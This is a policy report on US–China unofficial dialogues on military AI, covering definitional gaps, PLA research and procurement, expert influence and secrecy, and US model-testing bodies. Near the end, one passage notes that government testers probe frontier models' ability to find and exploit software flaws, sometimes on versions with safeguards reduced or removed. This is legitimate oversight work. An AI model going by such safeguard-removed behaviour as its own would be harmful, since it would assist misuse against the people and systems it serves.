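Members of both delegations have also written together. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Melanie Sisson, a Brookings fellow, proposes a way to decide which dangers the two governments should address first, and Kahl, Xiao and Sun Chenghao of CISS reply. Sisson divides an AI-powered military crisis into four phases: something triggers it, a military system acts, the action does damage, and governments respond. The trigger may be a technical failure, such as an error in the model, or a government's decision to use the system.

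The usual way to rank such dangers is to multiply the probability of each by the harm it would do, but Sisson points out that there is no accepted way to estimate the probabilities. Governments could instead count the foreseeable scenarios for each type of system, or start with the systems closest to deployment. Sun prefers the second approach, but would keep watching less mature systems because they can advance suddenly.

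Kahl worries more about whether either side could check that the other was keeping an agreement. The same AI software may run on civilian and military networks, and an observer usually can't tell a drone that uses AI from one that doesn't. Inspections to find out could expose military secrets. He therefore favors steps that require little inspection. For example, the two militaries could notify each other of exercises with drone swarms, share their principles for testing AI but not their code, and promise that a human will authorize any use of weapons when their ships or aircraft meet in peacetime.

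Xiao puts more weight on rebuilding trust and wants each side to define its security "red lines" and stop extending them. Chinese participants in the nuclear dialogues had similarly argued that confidence must come before technical cooperation. In September 2026 Brookings published another pair of American and Chinese essays, *Advancing human control of military AI*, about acceptable uses of the technology.

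### Building the glossary

Early in the dialogue, participants found they couldn't be sure what the other side meant by basic terms. Two experts could agree that a weapon must stay "under human control" when one meant that an operator approves each strike and the other meant that an operator can switch the weapon off. Xiao Qian said the teams drew encouragement from the joint glossary of nuclear terms that the five recognized nuclear powers published in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussions.

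The experts formed a terminology working group at the seventh round. At its first meeting, held by video, the group discussed which terms to include and agreed that each side would explain how it understood them, Tsinghua CISS reported. CISS proposed 64 terms and Brookings 42, and the two sides settled on 25 for "joint interpretation", according to CISS's *Interim Report* (2024) on the dialogue. At the ninth round, in February 2024, they compared their definitions of the first six, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction".

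Each team published its own list of definitions, drawing on its government's documents where it could, and did not try to write shared ones. The American list, Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), appeared that August. Xiao and Zhu describe the outcome as consensus on 25 terms, but the published definitions often differ, so the two sides cannot have agreed on what every term means.

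For example, the American experts use the Pentagon's definition of "autonomous weapon", which covers any weapon that can select and attack targets by itself once someone has activated it, even if an operator can override it. In Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), the Chinese experts follow a paper their government submitted to the United Nations in 2022, which divides autonomous weapons into "acceptable" and "unacceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, operates without any human intervention throughout its mission, cannot be stopped once activated, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that go beyond human predictions.

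Suppose the two governments agreed to ban unacceptable autonomous weapons. A drone that searches for targets and fires without human approval would be an autonomous weapon under the American definition. But if its operator could call it back, it would lack one of the five characteristics on the Chinese list, and China could say the ban didn't apply. An American negotiator who had not compared the definitions might think the agreement covered far more than it did.

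The two sides also define "meaningful human control" differently. The American definition requires that operators make informed decisions, know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful, and have proper training and a well-tested weapon. The Chinese experts note that the phrase is not an official military term. They take it to mean that a human confirms the critical steps, including just before a strike. An operator who sends a well-tested weapon to search a carefully chosen area for enemy radars might meet the American definition, but would have to confirm each attack to meet the Chinese one.

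On this point, the Chinese scholars' definition of meaningful human control is stricter than their government's category of unacceptable weapons. A weapon that can fire without human confirmation, but that a human can stop, would fail the scholars' definition without falling into the government's category. Anyone who mistook the scholars' definition for Chinese policy would expect Beijing to accept tighter limits than its policy implies.

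Some terms have no close equivalent. American officers use "decision point" to mean the time and place at which a commander expects to make a key decision, but the Chinese experts could offer only a general entry on decision-making. According to Xiao and Zhu, the teams also failed to agree on how "autonomy" differs from "intelligence".

Later additions cover broader risks. Each side defined nine risk terms after the Munich round of February 2025, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). In the American list, "strategic stability" now means that neither side has a rational incentive to start using military force, including conventional force, against the other. This is broader than the narrow nuclear sense. The American experts' threshold for "existential risk" is permanent harm to a fifth of the world's population, or the loss of half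 the world's infrastructure or livable environment. Many writers reserve the phrase for human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

Dong Ting, a CISS fellow who joined the working group in 2023, said that comparing definitions gave the two sides something to discuss when other subjects had become too difficult. The glossaries bind neither government, and Brookings says none of its definitions are official. Their practical value depends on whether negotiators and their interpreters use them.

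### Counting the participants

The table below sorts the published names by main occupation. Retired officers, military lawyers and specialists in war games count as military specialists. "Other" includes project staff, people from industry and people whose listed posts don't fit the main groups. The last row covers the Americans who led or addressed sessions in rounds ten to twelve, except the president of Brookings.

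| Group | Former officials | International relations scholars | Technical AI researchers | Military specialists | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American speakers, January 2025 panel (4) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Chinese speakers, January 2025 panel (3) | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Authors of the 2026 CISS report (5) | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CISS project team, April 2024 (17) | 0 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| CISS glossary group, 2024 (14) | 0 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
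| American session leaders, rounds 10–12 (9) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

The sample is too small and too selective to measure either country's expertise. All three Chinese panelists also wrote for the 2026 report, so the panel and the report together include only five different Chinese experts. Organizers may pick people for a public panel because they speak well in English. CISS also notes that a few important team members prefer not to be named, and some of them could be engineers. Classifying people by job title also misses some of their skills. Tucker Hamilton, who co-chaired a session in Munich, counts as a military specialist, but he used to run AI testing for the US Air Force.

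Still, technical researchers are scarce in every group. The two on the Chinese side are Liu Wei, who directs a laboratory on human–computer interaction in Beijing, and Xie Haibin, a professor at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. The shortage affects the discussion. Nobody on the January 2025 panel worked on building AI models, though the panelists discussed the prospects for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human thinking across many tasks. Ryan Hass of Brookings observed that his Chinese colleagues were more doubtful about it. Dong attributed the difference partly to philosophical traditions and partly to the pressure on Chinese startups to earn money quickly. Lu Chuanying, a specialist in cyberspace governance, did not believe the current technical path would lead to such systems, while Xiao said Chinese scientists were divided.

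The two sides also differ in their links to companies. In the Bali session on AI companies, the American speaker was Michael Sellitto, who handles geopolitics and security for Anthropic, and the Chinese speaker was Lu, a scholar. No employee of a Chinese AI company appears on the CISS rosters. Other Track 2 dialogues deliberately include industry. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of a dialogue on the digital economy in Beijing that October. The two delegations included people from industry, former officials and scholars, and the organizers published both membership lists with the joint recommendations.

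### Did the dialogue lead to the Lima statement?

Kahl said on the January 2025 panel that participants in the dialogue had agreed on keeping humans in control of nuclear launch decisions, and that he was "proud to say" Biden and Xi had endorsed the principle in Lima. He did not claim that the dialogue had led to their statement. Forrest did, crediting it to the publication of the glossary. This is doubtful, because none of the entries published in August 2024 deals with nuclear command.

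In April 2024, seven months before the Lima meeting, Brookings reported that the dialogue's two teams shared the view that humans must keep control of the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The governments could have learned of this from the dialogue. According to Xiao and Zhu, the two institutions invited official observers and submitted summary reports to government departments.

But the Biden administration had already committed to human control of American nuclear weapons in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, when Kahl was in charge of policy at the Pentagon. The American participants may therefore have brought the idea to the dialogue from the government. It is harder to tell whether the dialogue helped persuade Beijing to accept a joint statement, or helped Washington learn that Beijing would accept one.

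The people who negotiated the statement could provide better evidence. A Chinese official could say whether the CISS reports changed the Foreign Ministry's advice, or an American official could say whether the dialogue led the White House to raise the subject. Documents might also show that particular wording first appeared in the experts' drafts. Without such evidence, one can say only that the dialogue may have made agreement easier.

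The dialogue seems to have had limited influence on the two governments, judging by their first official AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024. Hass later called those talks "shambolic" and said that the two sides had arrived with different expectations about the agenda. The experts had by then been meeting for more than four years and could have helped to prepare one. Qi Haotian, a contributor to the 2026 report by Xiao and colleagues, writes that Track 2 dialogues have had "tangible policy impact" but gives no example. He also calls for breaking through bureaucratic barriers so that the experts' findings reach military decision-makers, which implies that they often do not.

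### The sceptics and Edelman's reply

Hass said he had heard doubts about Track 2 both in government and since leaving it. Sceptics question whether people without official posts can move such issues forward at all. The nuclear dialogues are a good example of their concern, since Beijing apparently turned down Obama's invitation against its own experts' advice.

Talks on AI also carry risks. *Topics for Track IIs*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, warns that participants could unintentionally disclose what their country's systems can do. The exchange may be uneven too. Schneider said the United States had published and openly discussed its policies on military AI, while the American experts were still waiting for comparable public statements from China.

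R. David Edelman, who has taken part in the dialogue for seven years, replied that its value lies in the ideas it can offer governments. He compared it to a United Nations group of experts on cybersecurity he once served in. Its members tried to anticipate where policy was going and reach a common understanding, and governments could then adopt or ignore the results. But governments chose the members of that group, so they had more reason to listen. Edelman's argument justifies holding the talks, since they require little from governments and may produce something useful, but it does not show that governments use the results.

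Hass added that progress comes unevenly. Several meetings may seem to achieve nothing before one moves the discussion forward. Judging the dialogue by a single round could therefore miss its value, but supporters could also use this argument to excuse any number of unproductive rounds. A fairer test is whether later rounds build on earlier ones. Lewis Dunn thought the nuclear dialogues had often failed to do this. The glossary does well on this test because the teams kept returning to it and adding terms.

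Another Track 2 series supports part of Edelman's case. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) reports that its American and Chinese experts met in Thailand in May 2024, around the time of the official talks in Geneva. According to the Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2024), participants were already working on shared definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons when Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI center, joined around 2020. He asked why governments would not want such work to inform official talks.

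Unofficial experts can also agree on a detailed text. In December 2024, after nearly two years of Track 2 discussions, American, Chinese, Indian and European experts completed a white paper on how to test military AI. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) explains that they wanted to see whether they could reach consensus on testing principles. Armed forces would still have to decide whether to follow those principles.

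### Capacity on the Chinese side

CISS has assembled a stable group of experts. Xiao said in January 2025 that it could draw on nearly thirty, who also met among themselves between rounds. CISS can bring in military institutions too. In May 2026, the month of the Beijing summit, researchers from the PLA's National Defense University and a government telecommunications institute joined a CISS discussion of frontier AI risks, according to Tsinghua CISS's *The 99th Security and Strategy Seminar* (2026). The group's main weakness is that it lacks people who build or test frontier models.

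CISS is well placed to pass on what it learns because the Foreign Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology commission research from it. Its experts also hold a similar dialogue with Europeans, which gives them more practice in explaining Chinese policy to foreigners. They cannot commit the PLA to anything, and even the staff of military universities who worked on the glossary did not speak for the armed forces. Continuity is also a strength, because Xiao has taken part since the first round.

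### Capacity on the American side

The American team has more people who have held senior government posts, as well as an employee of a leading AI company, but fewer who specialize in China. Of the nine session leaders in the table, only Hass has a main job focused on China. Most of the others work on defense or technology and have their main jobs outside Brookings, at institutions that include Stanford, MIT, Anthropic and the Pentagon's National Defense University.

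Former officials know how decisions get made and whom to call, but their influence may depend on which party is in power. Kahl, for example, served under Biden, and an administration that distrusts its predecessor's appointees has less reason to ask them what they learned in Bali or Dubai.

The dialogue has continued under Trump, Biden and Trump again, even after the official AI channel of 2024 lapsed. Its funding looks less secure, because CISS named only Minderoo as a supporter of the Bali round, and the Beijing and Hawaii dialogues had also depended on a single sponsor.

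## Research on military AI, and what each side can learn of the other

Experts in unofficial dialogues draw on the work of many researchers who never attend one. These researchers read the other country's military journals, search its purchasing records and try to work out how its armed forces would use AI. They are limited to what the other country lets them see, and the effect of their findings depends on who reads them at home.

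### American institutions

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which opened at Georgetown University in 2019, has done much of the public research on China's military AI. CSET's *Annual Report 2025* calls it the world's largest research organization on AI policy, and Longterm Wiki's summary of a CSET announcement puts its funding at more than $100 million over five years. Military AI is only part of its work. Of the six items dated September 2026 in *Reports*, CSET's list of publications, one is about AI in coalition warfare and another is about what a country would gain from winning an AI race, but the others are on subjects such as chip smuggling and the semiconductor workforce.

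RAND and CNA, two nonprofits that run federally funded research centers, also study the PLA. *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026), a review of Chinese thinking, cites a RAND study of the PLA's views on AI published in March 2026. The US Air Force has its own China Aerospace Studies Institute. *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* (Stokes, 2024), testimony to a congressional commission, relies on the institute's translations of Chinese documents and its survey of Chinese inventions for drone swarms. Stokes works at CNAS, which has a project on AI safety and stability. Some of the same people do the research and attend the talks. Colin Kahl, who leads the American delegation in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, co-wrote a 2025 CNAS report on AI and nuclear weapons with Stokes and others.

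The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment compares American military strength with that of other countries and looks decades ahead. It had only about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million, yet it foresaw China's military challenge several decades early, according to CNAS (2025). On March 13, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to close the office, reassign its staff and cancel related contracts (Breaking Defense, *Hegseth 'disestablishing' Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon's strategic analysis specialists*, 2025). *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025), a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, warned that the closure would weaken American analysis of Chinese strategy and make miscalculation more likely. The Pentagon later restored the office with a smaller budget, according to an encyclopedia article, *Office of Net Assessment*,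 but reopening it does not by itself bring back the analysts or the canceled research.

In May 2025 Hegseth also shrank the office that oversees weapons testing, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, to no more than 30 civilians and 15 military personnel, DefenseScoop reported. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes remaining staff who had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. Kahl has suggested that the two militaries share their principles for testing AI, but the Pentagon now has fewer people who could explain how it applies such principles to real weapons.

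### Chinese institutions

The PLA does much of China's research on military AI in its own academies. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a CSET study (Bresnick, 2024), reports that the PLA has told its Academy of Military Science to combine new technologies with new ways of fighting. The National Defense University has its own edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, one of the most authoritative public guides to PLA thinking. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology have written about AI's effect on crises and nuclear weapons. Engineers in the state-owned defense industry also publish.

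Chinese state think tanks study military AI as a foreign policy issue. In 2025 the journal of CICIR published Yang Nan's study of American AI weapons. The journal of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies published an article by Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao on how American military AI affects strategic stability. Universities also have specialists, including Qi Haotian at Peking University and researchers at Tsinghua's CISS.

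The PLA has also reorganized, so any American who had worked out which Chinese officers handled military AI had to do so again. In February 2024, Stokes told the congressional commission that the Strategic Support Force appeared to control most of the PLA's resources for developing AI. Bresnick reported that by June the PLA had split that service into three forces.

### Chinese journals as evidence

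Most of these Chinese specialists write in Chinese for Chinese readers, so Americans have studied them by collecting their articles. In *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities*, CSET examined 58 journal articles from 2016 to 2020 by PLA officers, defense engineers and academics. CSET reasoned that official plans are a poor guide to what a military is developing, and that people who work on the technology might be a better one.

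In the 58 articles, Chinese writers expected AI to make it easier to find and strike targets. They also thought it would undermine strategic stability, mostly by making miscalculation more likely and retaliation harder. Some named American systems that worried them, including a long-range anti-ship missile and software that finds and exploits weaknesses in computer networks. At home, they complained of too little data and computing power and of troops who did not understand the technology.

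Bresnick read 130 articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022, drawn from a snapshot of CNKI, China's largest academic database, and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles to developing or using it. People affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of these, defense industry staff 16, and academics at civilian universities 12. The authors doubted that the PLA could protect its networks or keep its communications working in an intense war. They also criticized its data, sensors and testing standards. Many did not trust AI systems enough to use them in combat, and feared that the systems might kill civilians, hit friendly forces or escalate a war.

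*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a study from Lancaster University in Britain, covers all 140 articles in the same database up to 2022 whose titles contain the Chinese words for both "intelligent" and "military". The caution that Bresnick found is rare in these articles. Two authors, Li Hao and Du Yanbo, warned that hasty adoption could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder", but the great majority wanted China to move quickly.

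The results differ largely because of how each study selected its sources. Bresnick chose articles because they discussed obstacles, so they were bound to contain concerns. The Lancaster study acknowledges that people who write about military AI tend to support it. The two results are also compatible, since an engineer can believe both that the PLA urgently needs AI and that its current systems are not good enough.

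### What the PLA asks to buy

Purchasing records are evidence of what the PLA intends to buy. An early CSET study analyzed 343 PLA equipment contracts, according to Stokes. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They translated the requests with a language model, then read a large share of them themselves and checked the Chinese originals.

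One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for software to detect American ships and submarines, interfere with satellite signals, or make and detect deepfakes. Budgets were usually small, and suppliers often had only three to six months to deliver. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign that the PLA is experimenting widely and expects some projects to fail.

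The most important requests for a security dialogue are probably those for decision-support systems, which gather information and suggest what a commander might do. Some of these systems were meant to collect news, social media posts and business data from around the world and predict political tensions or unrest. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA wants such systems partly because it distrusts its own officers' judgment. They suggest that Washington may have to rethink how it sends signals to China if software helps interpret them.

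If the United States moved a carrier away from Taiwan to calm a crisis, a Chinese AI system trained mostly on past exercises might classify the movement as preparation for an attack. *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* article by CSET researchers, describes a second danger, that a military could flood social media with false signals to confuse the other side's software and unintentionally cause an escalation. To discuss these risks, delegates would need to know what information the systems use and who checks their conclusions.

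Some of the people who know about Chinese military AI work at private companies. CSET found that nearly three-quarters of 338 organizations supplying AI-related products to the PLA were firms that reported no state ownership, and that these firms had won 764 contracts. The PLA is also adopting commercial language models, according to Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. The published CISS rosters don't include experts from such companies.

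### What these texts can prove

The PLA has published no official guidance on how it would fight with AI, and Bresnick thinks it keeps its definitions vague on purpose. Researchers therefore have to infer its plans from other kinds of material, each with its own gaps.

| Study | Material | What it shows best | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | 58 articles, 2016–2020 | What officers, engineers and academics expected of AI | Authors do not speak for the PLA |
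| Bresnick | 59 of 130 articles, 2020–2022 | Which obstacles Chinese specialists see | Chosen because they discuss obstacles |
| *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* | 140 articles, 1988–2022 | How often and why authors refer to the United States | Covers only titles with two particular words |
| Probasco and colleagues | More than 9,000 requests, 2023–2024 | What parts of the PLA wanted to buy | No classified requests, and no record of what worked |

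A journal article can show that Chinese specialists are discussing an idea and that an editor was willing to print it, but not that the PLA has adopted it. Even authors in the PLA may not know about its newest systems, and those who do may not have permission to write about them. Censors favor writing that expresses confidence in the PLA, so admissions of weakness deserve some weight. But engineers who want larger research budgets have a reason to write that China is falling behind.

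Open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, so Bresnick counted a recommendation to improve something as evidence that the author thought it was weak. This is reasonable, but he could have mistaken a routine suggestion for an admission of weakness. Bresnick and the Lancaster study also drew on the same database for overlapping years, so some of their agreement may come from reading the same articles.

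Chinese authors also borrow from Western ones, which makes their writing on nuclear weapons especially easy to misread. *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (Su and Yuan, 2023), an annotated bibliography, includes remarks by two PLA analysts who were following a 2019 article by the Western scholar James Johnson. It also quotes a Chinese list of ways to combine AI with nuclear weapons, which ends with launchers that have more autonomy to strike. Yuan's 2026 review gives nearly the same list as a summary of what Chinese analysts watch for in other nuclear powers, but an American reader of the bibliography might take the list for a Chinese plan.

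The purchasing requests are better evidence of what the PLA wants, although they do not show what its doctrine is. A request for deepfake software shows that some part of the PLA wanted it, but not that commanders have decided when to use it. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems. They did not try to count requests by technique or military task, because many were too vague or covered several techniques or tasks.

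### Escalation and nuclear command in Chinese writing

Chinese military theory treats a crisis as something that China can control and even exploit. PLA guidance from 2013 held that measured escalation could serve political goals, according to *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* (Bresnick, 2024). But Bresnick reviewed more than fifty Chinese articles on AI and future warfare, and almost all the writers who discussed escalation argued that AI would make it harder to control. Those who argued this included researchers at the National University of Defense Technology and scholars affiliated with the PLA Air Force. Their concerns included events moving too fast for commanders and an autonomous weapon doing something that nobody ordered. Some also feared that countries in a race would deploy systems before testing them properly.

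Leaders who shared this view would have a strong reason to keep talking in a crisis, but China's leaders have often done the opposite. They cut off military channels after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022, and Chinese officials did not answer the US defense secretary's calls during the spy balloon incident of 2023. Many of the specialists who worried about the danger worked inside China's military system, but Bresnick saw no sign in 2024 that their concerns would change official policy.

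Chinese authors disagree more about AI in and around NC3. A 2025 article from the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organization, reviews the debate. The US Defense Department believes that China is building sensors that would let it retaliate before an incoming missile lands. Some Chinese experts think AI could sort the data from such sensors and separate false alarms from real attacks, giving leaders more time. Others reply that an enemy could feed the system misleading data, or that the system would make mistakes because so little training data exists for nuclear events. The Lima statement does not settle this argument because it covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

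They also disagree about whether AI would let ordinary weapons destroy nuclear ones. A 2021 article in *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' newspaper, warned that drone swarms could get through air defenses and attack China's nuclear forces before it could retaliate. Other Chinese experts point out that drones with conventional explosives can do little damage to a reinforced silo, and would struggle to find launchers in mountain caves or submarines in a large ocean. American and Chinese engineers could usefully discuss this dispute, since much of it depends on physics and geography. If a swarm cannot destroy a silo, it is not a reason to build more missiles.

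The Jamestown article cautions that Chinese writing of this kind is of little use for predicting what the government will do, because China is secretive about its nuclear buildup and its plans for AI. But the writing does give American delegates a good idea of which arguments they will hear.

### How Chinese experts study American forces

Chinese writers on military AI discuss the United States more than any other foreign country. In the Lancaster sample, 90 of the 140 articles mention it, and references to it outnumber those to all other foreign countries combined. The earliest article, by Qian Xiaojiang in 1988, described American software for military decisions and urged China to "have some sense of urgency" about studying it.

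Few others followed until 2015. In late 2014 the American defense secretary, Chuck Hagel, introduced the "Third Offset" strategy, which Chinese strategists saw as a plan to use AI and other new technology to stay ahead of China and Russia. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go. AlphaGo had no military purpose, but Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defense University and two colleagues wrote about what it might mean for command in war. Their article became the most cited and most downloaded in the sample.

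The Lancaster study concludes that Chinese specialists measure their progress against the United States and treat it as a model to copy. It describes this as an opportunity, because careful American rules for military AI might influence Chinese ones. The same habit would also spread bad practice. If the Pentagon fielded weapons after less testing, Chinese officers could cite its example to justify doing the same.

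CSET found that the 58 articles tended to overestimate American military AI, and that some relied on outdated or mistaken projections of American spending and deployments. CSET compares this to the Cold War "missile gap", when Americans wrongly feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles. The United States publishes many plans for weapons that do not yet work or that it never builds, and a foreign reader can easily mistake a plan for a capability. American experts could correct such errors in a dialogue, although Chinese officers have reason to be skeptical when a rival tells them that its weapons are worse than they think.

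### How much each side can find out

China appears to have plenty of people who write about military AI. According to Bresnick, Chinese strategists and defense academics have published thousands of commentaries, reports and articles on future warfare, and English-speaking experts have read relatively few of them. The Lancaster study counted only Chinese articles, so it cannot show which country produces more research, but it does suggest that Chinese specialists regularly study the United States. Roberts had noticed a similar difference between the two sides in the nuclear dialogues.

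Much of the public American research also depends on a few people. Bresnick was the sole author of the study of obstacles and the review of articles on escalation, and he helped write the report on purchasing requests. If CSET lost its funding or a handful of researchers changed jobs, American delegates would soon be relying on outdated information.

The United States is more open than China about its policies. The Pentagon has published its directive on autonomous weapons, which requires that they be designed to let commanders exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. Stokes said in 2024 that China's uses of military AI were "still shrouded in secrecy", and that software is particularly hard for outsiders to track because satellites cannot photograph it.

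Still, Probasco and colleagues were surprised by how much the PLA disclosed in its purchasing requests, even about cyber operations and weapons in space. The PLA apparently had to be specific to attract companies that had never worked for it. The requests are no longer online, and the CSET report does not cite individual documents because they are sensitive. Scholars who want to check a quotation, including Chinese scholars who doubt it, therefore have to ask the authors.

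### Experts and decision-makers in China

The strongest evidence that Chinese experts have lost influence comes from nuclear policy. *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (Zhao, 2024) describes how the system has changed under Xi. Zhao, a Chinese nuclear specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, used to work in Beijing and now works in Washington.

He gives two reasons for the experts' decline. Xi demands absolute loyalty, so experts have a strong incentive to repeat his views and not question them. Tighter secrecy rules also keep many of them away from internal information and discussions. Around 2016, Chinese experts held a modest debate about whether the country should expand its nuclear forces, but Xi's interest in a stronger arsenal made it irrelevant. Some senior civilian experts later doubted the wisdom of building large numbers of missile silos, but the military view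 prevailed and they fell silent.

Many Chinese nuclear experts learned about the missile silos only when foreign researchers revealed them. State media said the sites were windmills, and many general security experts in China dismissed the foreign reports as disinformation. An American delegate could have known more about a Chinese weapons program than the Chinese expert across the table. Experts who don't know about a program can't explain what their country is building and why, which is one of the main purposes of a dialogue.

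According to Zhao, Chinese leaders still take expert advice, but they listen more than their predecessors did to military strategists who favor more nuclear weapons. Senior nuclear scientists are among those who have lost influence. Many of them met Western colleagues in earlier decades and came to support arms control. The people who know most about dialogue are now further from decisions than Zhu Guangya was in the 1980s, and the advisers closer to decisions have less reason to want dialogue.

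Zhao writes that the political climate also discourages nuclear experts from privately exchanging personal views or even public information. PLA authors who write on AI probably face similar limits when they meet foreigners, since editors can approve their articles before publication but not their answers to unexpected questions. The evidence for this is indirect because Zhao is writing about nuclear experts. Chinese participants argued openly among themselves in 2008, but that was before Xi came to power.

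Some of Zhao's account rests on private conversations that other researchers cannot check. It also covers a subject on which Xi has made his wishes clear. The party may leave specialists more room on military AI, because many of the questions are technical and the leadership has not yet taken a public position on them.

### Chinese objections

Chinese scholars dispute that their work goes unused. Qi (2026), in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, maintains that Track 2 talks have influenced policy. He also argues that China, as well as the United States, has tried to restrain military AI, citing China's proposals at the United Nations and the American directive on autonomous weapons as comparable efforts. He describes the Chinese approach as somewhat more regulatory but considers the two positions compatible in spirit.

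The comparison is uneven because the directive binds the Pentagon's own programs, while China's position papers are statements to other countries. Su and Yuan point out that China's 2021 paper on military AI contains no detailed measures, and that China has not defined what developing the technology responsibly means. Qi is more convincing when he writes that both governments fear falling behind and neither will readily give up an advantage. Both therefore have a reason to keep their most capable systems secret.

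The published debate on NC3 gives another reason to doubt that Chinese experts are silenced. Chinese authors disagree in print about whether AI can find submarines, whether drones threaten silos and whether commanders should trust AI with early-warning data. PLA researchers also describe their own side's weaknesses in journals run by the PLA or the defense industry. Chinese experts seem able to disagree about what the technology can do, even if they cannot openly question whether China should build more nuclear weapons.

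The Chinese argument in the nuclear dialogues, that the weaker side needs secrecy, also applies to AI, since most Chinese authors in these studies believe the United States is ahead. Publishing the weaknesses of a targeting system would harm China more if American forces already had a better one. But the argument does not apply to all information, since China could, for example, explain how it approves a new AI weapon without describing how any particular weapon works.

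### American secrecy

American experts also cannot see all of their own government's research. According to Eliot Cohen, a former State Department official quoted in The New York Times (2025), many of the Office of Net Assessment's products were highly classified, and some went to only one or two readers. The office could reach the Pentagon's top leaders, but its secret studies did not help scholars preparing to meet Chinese experts.

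In both delegations, secrecy keeps the people who know most about military AI from discussing it. An American with a security clearance may know how an AI targeting system performed in a trial but cannot tell a foreigner. A university researcher without a clearance can speak freely but knows only what the Pentagon and its contractors have published. Former officials remember classified programs that they are still not allowed to discuss, and their knowledge goes out of date.

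American experts can also lose access for political reasons. *China's AI Arsenal* reports that by March 2026 the US government had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which effectively barred the company from supporting the government. The paper describes this as harmful because it regards the companies that build frontier models as the world's leading experts on the technology. However, an American company can dispute such a decision in public, and American scholars can criticize it under their own names, which Zhao's Chinese colleagues have much less freedom to do.

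Congress provides another check that China lacks. Senator Warren's office (2026) wrote in August about the changes at the Pentagon's testing office and insisted that the law requires the testing office to produce an unclassified version of any classified report it sends Congress. These public versions also matter for dialogue, because without them an American scholar who told Chinese colleagues that the Pentagon tests its AI weapons carefully would have nothing to show them.

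## The bodies that test AI models in each country

The Pentagon's testing office deals with weapons, but private companies build frontier models, so a government that wants to discuss the dangers of these models with a rival needs other people who can test them. In the United States, CAISI does much of this work. It is a small agency that lost two directors in 2026 and largely stopped publishing its results. China has several capable laboratories but no comparable agency. The testers in both countries have no say over what happens to a dangerous model.

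Testers try to find out what a model could do on its own or for someone with bad intentions. They might ask it to find a flaw in software and write code to exploit it, then compare its performance with a human specialist's. Companies train their public models to refuse many such requests, and testers can learn little about a model's abilities from a refusal. Developers therefore often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that houses CAISI.

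### CAISI's agreements, money and directors

CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. MacKenzie reports in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it but kept it inside NIST. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), although NIST's website still uses the name CAISI as well.

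CAISI depends on voluntary agreements with AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first two in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new ones in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies can take part through a task force that CAISI convenes.

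The center does this with very little money. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what Britain spends on its counterpart. The think tank IFP puts the operating budget at $15 million. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to write the center into law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, and the White House science director has told lawmakers it would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The Associated Press describes the staff only as "tiny" and reports that people have been leaving.

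Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that no law sets out the center's responsibilities, so a bigger budget alone would not give it the authority to carry them out. Without such a law, an administration can also change the center's tasks, name or leadership whenever it likes.

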